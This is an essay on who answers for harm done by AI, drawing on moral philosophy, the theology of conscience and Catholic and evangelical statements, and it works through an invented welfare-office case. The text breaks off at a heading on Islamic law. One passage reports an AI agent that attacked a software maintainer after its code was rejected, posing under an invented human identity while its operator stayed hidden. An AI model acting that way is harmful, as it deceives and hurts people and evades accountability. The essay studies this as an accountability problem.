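# Who answers for AI: conscience, human responsibility and public accountability in theology, politics and law

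## Responsibility, accountability and liability: the distinctions the debate needs

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview, and some AI systems carry out long tasks with little supervision. When such a system does harm, people expect someone to answer for it. Many religious bodies, governments and philosophers hold that this must be a human being or a human institution, never the machine. People who share that principle can still disagree about what it requires, because "responsible" can mean having caused something, having a duty, deserving blame or having to pay. An invented case helps to distinguish these meanings.

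A city welfare office buys a system that reads payslips, bank letters and claim forms and recommends whether to continue or stop each claimant's payments. A software company, the developer, built it on a language model (software trained on huge amounts of text) that it rents from another firm. The office is the deployer, meaning that it uses the system on other people. The system attributes a stranger's payslips to a mother of two who has the same name and nearly the same date of birth, and it recommends stopping the family's payments. A caseworker with sixty recommendations to clear that day approves. Her screen shows a verdict and a confidence score but not the payslips, which take several minutes to call up. Her manager set the daily target and has left unopened for two months a notice from the developer warning that the system confuses people with common surnames. The family goes eleven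 weeks without money and falls behind on the rent before an appeal corrects the mistake.

### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew the standard distinctions in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah G. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* quotes in full. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because of his role. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, because he caused it. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible, and a storm can also be a cause. The doctors judged him sane enough to be responsible for his actions. The courts found him legally responsible, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for many deaths.

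Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapted Hart's scheme in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They assume that adults have mental capacity and distinguish causal, role, legal and moral responsibility.

To be causally responsible for an outcome is to be one of its causes, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the welfare office, the set includes the system's recommendation, the caseworker's approval and the rule that an approval stops the money. If any of these had been missing, the rest would not have cut the family off, so each is a cause. The manager's target belongs in the set only if the caseworker would have opened the payslips given more time. Software can be a cause under this test, just as a storm can, so "the AI caused it"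 can be true without settling who is to blame.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The caseworker's job is to check recommendations, and the manager's is to make checking possible. Porter and colleagues suggest that a fairly assigned role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable in practice and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The caseworker's role fails the last two tests because she cannot check sixty files properly and still meet the target.

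Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty under law to compensate for harm or suffer a penalty. A negligence claim, the usual route in common-law countries, requires that the defendant breached a duty of care owed to the claimant, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The family would probably do better to appeal against the decision itself. That remedy belongs to public law, which governs public bodies. Porter and colleagues leave public law out of their scheme, which is a sizeable omission for anyone thinking about government use of AI.

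Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. Neither causing harm nor holding the relevant post is enough to establish it.

### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually accept two conditions for being morally responsible for an act. The person must have had enough control over it and must have been aware of the relevant facts. The legal philosopher Antony Duff illustrates both in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) with a guest who knocks over a Ming vase. If a child charged down the hall and shoved the guest into the vase, the guest lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind a door that the guest then opened, the guest did not know it was there and could not have been expected to. In both cases the guest helped to cause the breakage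 but is not to blame.

The caseworker had some control, since she could have rejected the recommendation or called up the payslips. The case for holding her responsible is weaker on knowledge, because she had no idea that the payslips were a stranger's and nobody had passed on the warning about surnames. She did know that she was approving without looking. How much she is to blame for that depends on whether she could realistically have looked sixty times a day.

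The manager did not know about the surname problem either, but ignorance excuses only people who are not at fault for it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act or omission that leaves someone ignorant, such as leaving the notice unopened, a "benighting act". Most philosophers would say that someone who is to blame for a benighting act is also to blame for what follows from it. Volitionists agree, but they would blame the manager for ignoring the notice only if she realised at the time that this was wrong and what might come of it. If she did not, they look for an earlier lapse and apply the same test to it. Few people ever knowingly decide to stay ignorant, so this argument would excuse many people who act in ignorance.

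Critics answer with the example of a babysitter who forgets that an infant has a food allergy and feeds it the wrong thing. She still seems to be at fault, even though she was not thinking of the allergy at the time. They add that if blame required such awareness, people could avoid it simply by not thinking about what they are doing. For organisations this reply seems decisive, or nearly so, because otherwise an office could clear its whole staff of blame by keeping them too busy to think about what they are doing.

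The developer knew that the system would wrongly cut off somebody, but not that it would be this family. Philosophers disagree about how specific foresight has to be. Some require a belief about exactly the kind of event that occurred, while others accept a belief that someone might come to harm. The developer meets the knowledge condition on the looser view, and quite possibly on the stricter one, since it had warned that payments could be wrongly stopped. Whether it did wrong then depends on whether a notice was enough or it should have fixed the fault before selling the system. The firm that supplied the language model, by contrast, may never have heard of the welfare office.

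So the manager is the clearest candidate for blame, the caseworker perhaps bears a little, and the developer's share depends on what else it could have done. If nobody could have foreseen the mix-up, there might be no one who met both conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

### Accountability: an actor and a forum

The family may care less about who deserves blame than about getting an explanation from someone with the standing to give one. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a definition that much of the AI literature has adopted. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The word comes from bookkeeping, and Bovens traces its roots to 1085, when William I of England required landholders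 to render a count of what they possessed. The direction has since reversed, and rulers now render accounts to citizens.

Suppose a committee of the city council summons the director of the welfare office. She must first inform it how many recommendations the office approved, how many were wrong, who chose the system and on what grounds. Publishing a web page about the office's use of AI would not be enough, because openness does not by itself place anyone before a body that scrutinises them. Bovens therefore treats it as a precondition of accountability. The committee then asks her why nobody opened a warning for two months and why the screen hid the payslips. It goes on to pass judgement, which may be favourable. Finally, the director may face consequences, from bad headlines to a formal penalty. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He avoids the word "sanction", partly because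 an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, often has no power to punish but can still be very effective at securing redress.

All of this happens after the event, or at least concerns conduct that the actor must justify. The caseworker checks each recommendation beforehand, which is a form of control. An office can have plenty of control and very little accountability, or the reverse.

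The director will probably face more than one forum. A court will ask whether the office acted lawfully, an auditor whether it spent money sensibly, and elected representatives whether the policy was any good. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The forums face the opposite problem, that of many hands: so many people contributed to the outcome that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. Bovens lists four ways round it: a forum can hold to account the organisation, the official at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what that person did. He thinks the individual approach is the fairest and the any-member approach is hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt. But to apportion shares, a forum must find out who did what, which is the original difficulty. It can get an answer sooner from the organisation or its head, but this causes some injustice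 if punishment follows.

Writers on AI use "accountability" inconsistently. Some use it to mean blameworthiness. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, ties it to whether people experience an outcome as their own and therefore take on the duty to explain it. Bovens points out that French, German, Spanish and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent and do not separate accountability from responsibility. International statements that call for "human responsibility" may therefore mean that people should take the blame, explain what happened, or both.

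### Accountable without blame, liable without either

Suppose now that the director took up her post a week after the payments stopped. She did not buy the system, set the target or ignore the notice, so nobody could reasonably blame her. The committee can still summon her and insist on an account, because the duty to give one comes with the post.

Duff finds a similar difference in private life between having to answer for harm and being to blame for it. A driver who hits a parked car owes its owner an explanation, and the owner could fairly resent a driver who walked off without giving one. But the explanation may clear the driver of all blame, for example if the steering failed despite careful maintenance or a small boy ran into the road. Some criminal statutes work the same way. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper must answer in court once the prosecution has proved that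 the food was unsafe, but she avoids conviction if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. A law on AI could place the same burden on deployers, who generally know more than claimants about how they use their systems.

Liability can part company with both. Under strict liability a claimant need not prove that the defendant was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends this kind of liability to manufacturers of defective software. A developer that had tested its product with every reasonable care could still owe compensation. It might also pay quickly and never explain itself to anyone, since a claim that does not depend on carelessness gives a court less reason to ask how the company worked. (Whether a lost welfare payment is the sort of damage that such a law covers is a separate matter.)

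Duff objects strongly to strict liability in criminal law because a conviction can condemn someone who did nothing wrong. One of his examples is the offence of being found drunk in a highway, which a person can commit even if police officers carried him there. An order to pay compensation carries much less condemnation, or none, so his objection has less force against it.

Accounts differ on whether a liable party must have caused the harm. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. *What's my role?* (2024) allows that a party can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, as when an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed. Both can be right if liability requires that someone's wrongful act caused the harm, but not necessarily the act of the party who pays.

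### Why trained systems raise the question again

Officials made mistakes with computers long before modern AI. In an ordinary program, the error in the welfare case would be in an instruction, perhaps one that treats two records as the same person whenever the name and birth year match. An investigator could find that instruction and ask why someone wrote it that way.

A trained system contains no such line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how such models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. A model consists of layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. During training it works through a vast number of examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts those strengths so that it does better. The result is a very large collection of numbers that works well on most inputs. The tendency to merge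 two women with the same name is somewhere in those numbers, but nobody put it there on purpose.

The makers cannot fully explain it either. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares training to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. He writes that when a model summarises a document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses one word over another. Researchers have identified tens of millions of concepts inside one commercial model and traced some of the steps by which models reach an answer. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) still reported that the leading companies do not fully understand their systems.

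A model's opacity does not by itself remove responsibility for its errors, because a developer can know that the model makes a certain kind of error without knowing why. The developer in the welfare case had found the surname problem by testing. Khomkhunsorn makes a similar point about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where the risk to life is foreseeable in principle even if the individual failure is not. Opacity weakens accountability even less. When the committee asks the director to justify what her office did, she can explain why it trusted a system with a known weakness without explaining how the system works internally. Opacity is most damaging when an error is of a new kind that no test had revealed.

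Responsibility is also harder to assign when many parties are involved. One company may collect data and train a general model, another adapt it, a third build it into a product and a fourth use that product on the public. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a study of AI hiring tools, argues that even if all of them cooperated fully, none could see enough to audit the whole system. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the organisation that uses the system remaining primarily responsible. In the welfare case, the office would be primarily responsible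 and the developer secondarily.

It may be impossible to identify even the operator of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through its own series of actions, though the operator is the obvious first person to ask about its conduct. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident involving OpenClaw, a freely available agent. After the maintainer of a software project rejected code submitted by an OpenClaw agent, the agent attacked the maintainer. It used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries, because they contain no actor able to justify conduct and bear consequences. They acknowledge that this holds only while the arrangement lasts. A rule requiring every agent to have a registered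 operator would supply the missing actor, at least where it was enforced.

There was a director to summon in the welfare case, but no equivalent for the agent's victim. The two cases raise the main questions in the debate over AI and responsibility. Could a machine ever answer for what it does, or does that require something only people have, such as a conscience? If machines cannot answer, is there always a person who fairly can? And what rules and procedures should institutions use to make someone answer when everyone involved wants to pass the responsibility to someone else?

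## What conscience is, and why it binds a person to answer

Whether someone needs a conscience to answer for an act depends on what a conscience is. In everyday speech, the word often means just the discomfort that follows a wrong. Theologians and philosophers usually mean a person's judgement that one of their own acts is right or wrong, which that person feels as binding. The most influential version of this view comes from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, in his textbook *Summa Theologiae*.

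### Knowledge applied to an act

Aquinas thinks that all reasoning, whether about what is true or what to do, has to begin from something the reasoner knows without having worked it out. He concludes that people know some practical principles by nature, the most basic being that they should do good and avoid evil. In the article *Whether synderesis is a special power of the soul*, he calls this settled grasp of first principles synderesis, and he holds that nobody is mistaken about these principles.

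Conscience is the use of that knowledge in a particular case. Another article, *Whether conscience be a power?*, argues that it is an act and not a faculty of the mind. People say that conscience witnesses when a person recognises that they did something, binds when they judge that they should or should not do it, and accuses or excuses when they judge that what they did was bad or good. The caseworker who stopped a family's benefits on an AI system's advice could recognise that she approved the file without opening the payslips, judge that she ought to open them next time, and judge that she wronged the family.

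The first principles are so general that they leave plenty of room for error when a person applies them to a case. The caseworker may know that she must not deprive people of what is theirs, and still approve because she mistakes a stranger's payslips for the mother's.

Feeling has a smaller part in Aquinas's account of conscience than in that of his contemporary Bonaventure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Conscience*, Bonaventure explained guilt as the frustration of a natural desire for good. Official Catholic teaching has stayed closer to Aquinas, and the Catechism of the Catholic Church defines conscience as a judgement of reason about a concrete act.

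### Why a mistaken conscience still binds

Aquinas holds that a mistaken conscience binds even when it commands something bad or forbids something good. Some theologians held that it binds only in indifferent matters, such as whether to pick a leaf off the ground. Aquinas disagrees because people can only choose an option as they understand it. Someone who does what they think is wrong has chosen to do wrong as far as they can tell, even if the act is in fact good. He applies this even to faith in Christ, which he considers necessary for salvation, so a person who sincerely thought such faith evil would be wrong to adopt it.

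Aquinas argues that someone who scorns a Roman proconsul's order, believing it to be the emperor's, scorns the emperor. He is answering a possible objection that human judgement cannot bind against God's command, just as a proconsul's order does not bind against the emperor's.

A person who obeys a mistaken conscience can still do wrong. Aquinas counts the killing of the apostles as wrong, even though the killers thought they were serving God. Whether a mistake excuses someone depends on how it arose. It does not excuse people who wanted not to know, or who neglected to find out what they had a duty to know, but it does excuse those who were ignorant of a circumstance without any negligence. A man who believes it is his duty to sleep with another man's wife has no excuse, because he ought to know God's law, but a man who mistakes her for his own wife does. People whose mistake is culpable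 do wrong whether or not they follow their conscience, but Aquinas says they can escape this by correcting the mistake.

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a hard case for this view. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, and his conscience, formed in a slave-owning town, torments him for it. He sets out to turn Jim in but cannot bring himself to do it. It is difficult to accept that Huck wills badly in protecting Jim, as Aquinas's rule implies, because he acts against his conscience. A modern follower of Aquinas can reply that handing Jim over would also have been wrong, and that Huck needed to see that his town was mistaken about slavery. This reply is consistent, but it gives little help to Huck, who has to decide quickly.

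### Command, trial and conversation

In *Conscience* (1875), John Henry Newman describes conscience chiefly as something that commands. Newman, an English convert to Catholicism, was answering the politician William Gladstone, who had argued that Catholics could not obey the pope and remain loyal subjects. He calls conscience "the aboriginal Vicar of Christ", a representative of God that comes before any pope. In his view, a priest who sincerely believed lotteries were immoral would sin by obeying a papal order to hold one, even if he was wrong and had made too little effort to find out.

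Newman argues that conscience "has rights because it has duties", and complains that his contemporaries had turned it into a right of self-will. In his view, anyone who means to disobey the pope on grounds of conscience bears the burden of proof and must first use serious thought, prayer and "all available means" of judging rightly.

The Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et spes* (1965) combines the two accounts. People find in their conscience a law they did not make and must obey, and there they are alone with God. The document says that conscience often errs through ignorance the person could not have overcome, and that it keeps its dignity when it does. It does not say this of people who care little for truth, or whose conscience has gone nearly blind through habitual sin. It adds that each person must account for their life before God, so people must answer to someone else even for what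 they judge in private.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant describes conscience as an inner court. He reasons that if the accused and the judge were simply the same person, the prosecution would always lose, so people have to think of the judge as someone else, real or ideal, who can see into the heart. Kant identifies this judge with God. But Eldem points out in *Kant's Conception of Conscience* that Kant allowed in his lectures that people who do not believe in God can have a conscience if they have moral principles.

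Kant also claims that conscience cannot err. Eldem explains this through two roles. Before an act, conscience examines whether the person has looked into all the relevant facts, and afterwards it judges what they did. In Kant's view, people can be wrong about whether an act is right, but not about whether they believe it is right or whether they have examined the question. That seems too confident, since people do persuade themselves that they checked. Still, a person is unusually well placed to say whether they did.

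Hannah Arendt wrote *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964) after the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. In it she asks why a few Germans refused to take part. She concludes that they asked whether they could go on living with themselves afterwards, and refused to murder because they were unwilling to live with themselves as murderers, not because they had better rules than other people. She thinks that asking this question takes no special intelligence, only the habit of silent conversation with oneself that she calls thinking.

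In *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises*, Formosa argues that conscience in Arendt's sense can only hold a person back from acting, because thinking keeps undermining reasons for action and never settles on one. So it might stop the caseworker from approving a file, but on this account it could not direct her to report the fault. Formosa also objects that Arendt generalises from Socrates, who would rather have died than be at odds with himself. Most people will put up with some self-disapproval for money or a quiet life.

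### Conscience as learned feeling

Sceptics explain conscience without appealing to a moral law. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became intelligent enough. He imagined a bird that leaves her chicks behind because the urge to migrate is briefly stronger than her maternal instinct. Once the urge had passed, a bird with a good enough memory would be tormented by the thought of her young dying in the cold. Remorse, on this view, is the feeling of a lasting social instinct after a passing impulse has overridden it. Darwin added that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

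Others stress training over instinct. An address published by the Archdiocese of Sydney, which is not a neutral source, sums up the Marxist and Nietzschean versions as a "social policeman" constructed by a controlling community. Newman listed such theories with some scorn, including the argument that guilt is irrational because every choice is the effect of earlier causes. He said he would assume the divine origin of conscience as a first principle, and he did not try to refute the theories that denied it.

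Explaining where a judgement comes from does not show that it is false, since people learn arithmetic from their teachers and it is still true. But Arendt's own evidence gives the sceptic a good deal of support. She reports that the most respectable members of German society were the first to give way, and that they exchanged one set of values for another as easily as a people might change its table manners. She says Eichmann's conscience rebelled at cruelty but not at murder. Formosa calls the conscience Arendt attributes to such people "artificial", something society has put there and can presumably replace.

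I doubt this leaves Newman's claim of divine authority much support outside religious belief. It weakens the more modest claim, that people judge their own acts and feel bound by those judgments, less. The managers of a welfare office can rely on that tendency in their staff whether it came from God, natural selection or upbringing, as long as they remember that the same staff can learn to feel comfortable with almost anything.

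### What the caseworker should have checked

In Aquinas's terms, the caseworker's mistake about the payslips is ignorance of a circumstance, which excuses her unless she neglected to find out something she had a duty to find out. She certainly had a duty to check that the evidence concerned the right person. Comparing the address or employer on the payslips with the claim form might well have exposed the mistake.

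She could not have done this for every file. If each set of payslips takes five minutes to call up, all sixty would take five hours, not counting the time to read them. But some wrong approvals do more harm than others. Suppose ten of the day's sixty recommendations are to stop a family's payments. Calling up the payslips for those ten would take fifty minutes, and those are the cases where a wrong approval could leave someone unable to pay rent.

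Kant gives a reason for sorting the files this way. Timmermann explains in *Quod dubitas, ne feceris* that Kant holds people must not do anything while they doubt whether it is wrong. The Latin title is Pliny's version of the rule and means "what you doubt, do not do". Applied to every decision, the rule would paralyse people. Someone unsure whether to jump in after a drowning friend or call the coastguard would do neither. Timmermann argues that Kant meant the rule only for acts that might violate another person's rights. One of Kant's examples is an inquisitor who condemns a heretic to death and can never be certain that he is entitled to do so.

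Stopping a benefit is much less grave, but it too may take from people something they have a right to. The caseworker would have to be satisfied that the family was no longer entitled to it. Kant asks for her own honest conviction after a proper examination, so she need not rule out every forged payslip. But a confidence score could hardly satisfy her while the evidence remained unopened, because she could not honestly say she had examined the case properly.

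If even ten files a day were too many, her duty would change, because nobody is obliged to do the impossible. She could still tell her manager that she was not really checking, or decline to approve the cases she had not read. Saying nothing because she would rather not know the answer would come close to what Aquinas calls directly voluntary ignorance. He would probably be harder on the manager, who had a duty to read the developer's warning. Aquinas's test does not seem to require that the manager realised at the time that ignoring the warning was wrong, so it would rule out that excuse, which volitionists allow.

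Habit makes all this harder. Formosa quotes a remark from Kant's lectures that a conscience can get used to vice the way a person gets used to tobacco smoke. A caseworker who felt uneasy the first time she approved something without reading it may feel nothing the thousandth time, though she still has a duty to look.

### Helping with someone else's wrong

Catholic moral theology has separate principles for judging people who contribute to a wrong that someone else commits. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian theologian, gave them their classic statement. A person who shares the wrongdoer's aim cooperates formally. A person who contributes without sharing it cooperates materially, like a locksmith who unknowingly sells tools to a burglar. John Paul II's encyclical *Evangelium vitae* (1995) holds that nothing can justify formal cooperation in attacks on innocent life, such as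 abortion and euthanasia, even if the civil law requires it. Material cooperation may be permissible, depending on how serious the harm is, how close the contribution is to it, and whether the person has a good enough reason to go along.

There has to be a wrongdoer to cooperate with. The caseworker can share her manager's aims, but she cannot share the AI system's unless it has aims of its own in the morally relevant sense, which is a separate dispute. Suppose the manager wants to save money by cutting off families who are unlikely to appeal. If she approves the files to help with this, she cooperates formally. If she knows of the plan, hates it and approves the files to keep her job, she does not share the aim. But her approval directly stops the money, and theologians usually treat such an immediate contribution almost as severely as formal cooperation.

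In the original case, no one set out to deprive families of money they were owed, so the caseworker's approval is better described as her own careless act than as help with someone else's. The distinction is more useful further up the supply chain. An engineer at the firm that rents out the language model contributes only remotely. If the developer knows that the office ignores its warnings and renews the contract anyway, its contribution is much closer, and it needs a better reason for renewing than the fee.

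The obvious weakness is that outsiders cannot see intentions, so almost anyone can claim to have cooperated only materially. Against such claims, Arendt argues that an adult who obeys an order supports the person who gave it, and that the right question is "Why did you support?" She also warns that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil. She accepts powerlessness as an excuse, but it would not cover a caseworker who could have asked for a lower target.

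### Structures of sin

The target, the screen and the unread warning together made it likely that whoever was sitting at the desk would approve a bad recommendation. John Paul II called arrangements that lead people into wrongdoing in this way "structures of sin". He developed the idea in the 1980s, when Latin American liberation theologians were arguing that unjust systems, as well as unjust people, caused poverty and oppression.

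John Paul II accepted that sinful social structures exist, but he held people responsible for them. In *Reconciliatio et paenitentia* (1984) he wrote that social sin is the accumulation of many personal sins, and that an institution or structure is not itself the subject of moral acts. Responsibility lies with those who cause or exploit an evil, with those who could limit it but do not, out of laziness, fear or indifference, and with those who take refuge in the supposed impossibility of changing the world. *Sollicitudo rei socialis* (1987) adds that individuals build these structures and make them hard to remove, and that the structures then lead to further sins.

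So an investigator who finds a structure of sin in the welfare office has more people to question. Somebody set a target that left no time to read, somebody designed a screen that didn't show the payslips, and others saw the problem and kept quiet.

Arendt reaches a similar position without the theology. Eichmann's defence portrayed him as a small cog in a machine. She replies that a court tries a person, and will ask a defendant who calls himself a cog why he became one or continued to be one. She treats the system as a circumstance that may reduce blame but does not remove it. She is equally opposed to spreading guilt over everyone, because "where all are guilty, no one is". A new government takes on responsibility for what its predecessors did, but she calls this political responsibility and distinguishes it from guilt. The director who took over the office a week after the payments stopped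 is in much the same position as that government.

Both writers assume that individuals are at fault. John Paul II's structures consist of personal sins, so his account barely covers harm that arises when everyone has acted reasonably but the parts combine badly. Whether AI produces many such cases is disputed, but the welfare office example, at least, includes plenty of ordinary individual faults.

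### Private judgement and public account

A critic may object that none of this is useful to the public, because nobody else can inspect a person's conscience and even those who think most highly of conscience admit that it is unreliable. Newman calls the sense of right and wrong fitful, easily puzzled and biased by pride and passion. A committee that asked the caseworker why she approved the file could not accept "my conscience is clear" as an answer, since Eichmann's conscience was apparently clear on the points that mattered.

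The objection succeeds against anyone who would let one person's conscience settle the matter for others, but the traditional writers did not claim this. Newman cites the cardinal and canon lawyer Jacobatius (Domenico Giacobazzi), who held that a man who cannot stop believing that a papal order is sinful must follow his own conscience and patiently bear it if the pope punishes him. His conscience decides what he does, but it does not oblige the pope to agree with him or give him a right to escape the consequences.

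In his reading of Arendt, Formosa distinguishes critical thinkers, who treat their conclusions as provisional until they have tested them against other people's, from thinkers who suppose they can make up their minds alone. His example of the second kind is Martin Heidegger, a profound philosopher who joined the Nazi party in 1933. On this view, closing a conscience to public questioning makes it worse as well as less useful.

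Conscience can also make people willing to answer, which institutions find difficult to do themselves. The office's computer can record that the caseworker never opened the payslips, but not that she doubted the system in her first week or that colleagues did too. An inquiry will learn of these doubts only if someone tells it, and it can then check that account against the records. Better still, a caseworker who feels bound to answer for her approvals may raise the problem before any family loses money. How often people do so is a question for experiments and case histories.

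A committee can use documents, witnesses and the threat of dismissal to extract an account from a director who feels no remorse. Courts do the same to companies, which have no conscience in Aquinas's sense. Conscience explains why a person is bound to answer even when nobody is asking, but it does not show that only a being with a conscience can be called to account. Excluding machines on that ground therefore requires a further argument.

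## The religious case that humans must answer for AI

The Catholic Church has offered such an argument in two documents. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) is a note by two of its departments on how artificial and human intelligence differ. Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is an encyclical, a pope's formal letter on a question of faith or morals. Leo signed it on 15 May and published it on 25 May. Neither text sets out its reasoning step by step, but paragraphs 39 and 44 to 46 of the note and paragraph 99 of the encyclical support this reconstruction:

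1. To be morally responsible, a being must decide freely, follow a conscience and accept the consequences of its decisions.
2. AI systems have neither this freedom nor a conscience.
3. So an AI system cannot be morally responsible for what it does.
4. People design AI systems, set their goals and choose to rely on them, and a person who delegates a task to a system keeps the duty to answer for it.
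5. So human beings must answer for what AI systems do, and it must be possible to find out which human beings.

### How the steps fit together

The freedom in the first premise includes the ability to decide, as well as to choose among options. The Vatican takes this distinction from Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, who said that a machine chooses among possibilities by fixed criteria or statistical inference, but people can also decide "in their hearts". In the welfare office, the system recommends stopping a payment when the evidence fits a pattern, and the caseworker can ask whether that is a good enough reason to leave a family without money.

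Leo supports the second premise mainly by listing what AI systems lack. They have no body, undergo no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain and do not mature through relationships. They also lack a moral conscience, he writes, because they do not judge good and evil, see what a situation ultimately means or carry responsibility for what follows. The last reason looks circular, since the argument is supposed to show that machines cannot be responsible. Leo may mean only that the consequences never reach the machine, which is true and avoids the circularity. The software that stopped the family's payments, for example, did not fall behind on rent or fear dismissal.

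The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Someone who gives a competent colleague a job can usually hand over some of the responsibility too, because the colleague can object, refuse and explain herself afterwards. Software can take over the task but, if the first three premises are right, none of the responsibility. The Vatican concludes that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". It adds that even systems that learn for themselves pursue goals humans gave them.

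The Vatican also wants regulators to keep "all legal entities" accountable for their use of AI. That includes companies, which have no conscience of their own, so the Vatican evidently thinks that something without a conscience can be accountable. But a company is partly made up of people who have consciences and can explain what it did, whereas the people who built, sold or used an AI system are not part of it.

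### What Leo adds

Leo begins with decisions about jobs, credit, public services and reputation. He writes that when an institution lets an algorithm select who is worthy "without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment", political responsibility disappears along with compassion. The exclusion looks neutral, so it is hard to object to. The mother in the welfare case would find it far harder to dispute a confidence score than an official's accusation that she hid income.

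He concludes that AI is not morally neutral, because every technical tool embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise and how to classify people. Someone had to decide how the welfare system should weigh a payment wrongly continued against one wrongly stopped, and someone decided that the screen would show a verdict without the payslips. Anna Rowlands (2026), a theologian who spoke at the encyclical's launch, said that today's technologies "bear moral architectures". Designers are therefore answerable for these choices even when everyone uses their product as intended, though the tool itself does not become a moral agent.

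Leo therefore wants responsibility defined at every stage, from design to use. He uses "accountability" to mean that people can find out who has to explain and justify a decision, who has to monitor it and who, if necessary, has to challenge it and put right any harm. Bovens's definition does not require a remedy, so it could be met if a council committee questioned the welfare director closely and then dismissed her while the family was still in arrears. Leo's standard would also require someone to put right the harm to the family.

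His sentence is less clear about who challenges a decision. Read literally, it means that the people who justify a decision also challenge it, which would be a weak check. But he calls for independent oversight in the next paragraph, and in a later passage quoted by OSV News he says that decisions on credit, hiring and services must be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight".

Leo's most distinctive point is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. He says it is not enough for a few people to choose the values, because their moral vision then becomes "the invisible infrastructure of these systems". He wants people to be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and hold them to shared standards of social justice. The philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), replies that people can agree on something bad or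 trivial, and that disagreement about how to live may be valuable. He would prefer to organise AI so that no one set of voices drowns out the others. Harcourt takes Leo to be asking for an ethical code, which is more than Leo's paragraph says, but his objection also applies to shared standards. Open discussion can still force the people who chose the values to defend them, though it cannot guarantee that the values are good.

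Leo applies similar demands to the Church. He writes that it must listen to victims of abuse, acknowledge the harm, make reparation and regularly assess how ministers carry out their responsibilities. Rober, a scholar quoted by the National Catholic Reporter, thinks Leo wants the Church to purify itself so that it can be a credible counterexample. Unless it does, its advice on accountability would be hard to take seriously, given how often bishops have concealed abuse.

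Secular critics mostly wanted the encyclical to go further. *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age* (Cusack, 2026) reports that the New York Times called it "disappointingly mild". Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) finds it dated because it concentrates on problems that others have written about for years, such as algorithmic bias, water use and control of data. It also points out that the encyclical never discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, although the Vatican's note had done so a year earlier. This omission matters for the fourth premise because the Vatican admits that people may lose some control over systems that learn independently. A person who can no longer take back a delegated task can still answer for having delegated it, but perhaps for little that happens afterwards.

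### Evangelicals and the Rome Call

American evangelicals had reached a similar conclusion in April 2019, when the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, launched a statement on AI. The Biblical Recorder reported nearly 70 signatories. The *Evangelical Statement of Principles* accepts AI as an aid to moral decisions but denies that technology can have moral agency or responsibility. It also denies that humans "can or should" cede their accountability to any AI "that will ever be created". The "should" matters because even if people cannot cede their accountability, they can act as though they had, for example by approving whatever the screen recommends.

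The signatories' reason is that God will judge only human beings for their actions. They connect moral agency with being made in God's image and, according to Christianity Today (2019), object to any technology that usurps the dominion God entrusted to humanity. No advance in engineering could change any of this, so their claims can apply to every future machine.

The Rome Call for AI Ethics shows that people can agree on principles for AI without sharing the reasons for them. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, signed it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Responsibility is one of the Call's six principles, and its section on ethics begins with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience". Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and Buddhist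 and other Asian religious leaders followed in Hiroshima in 2024. The Call is voluntary, and its text has to be very general to suit both software companies and leaders of different religions.

### Islamic law: who is bound, and who pays

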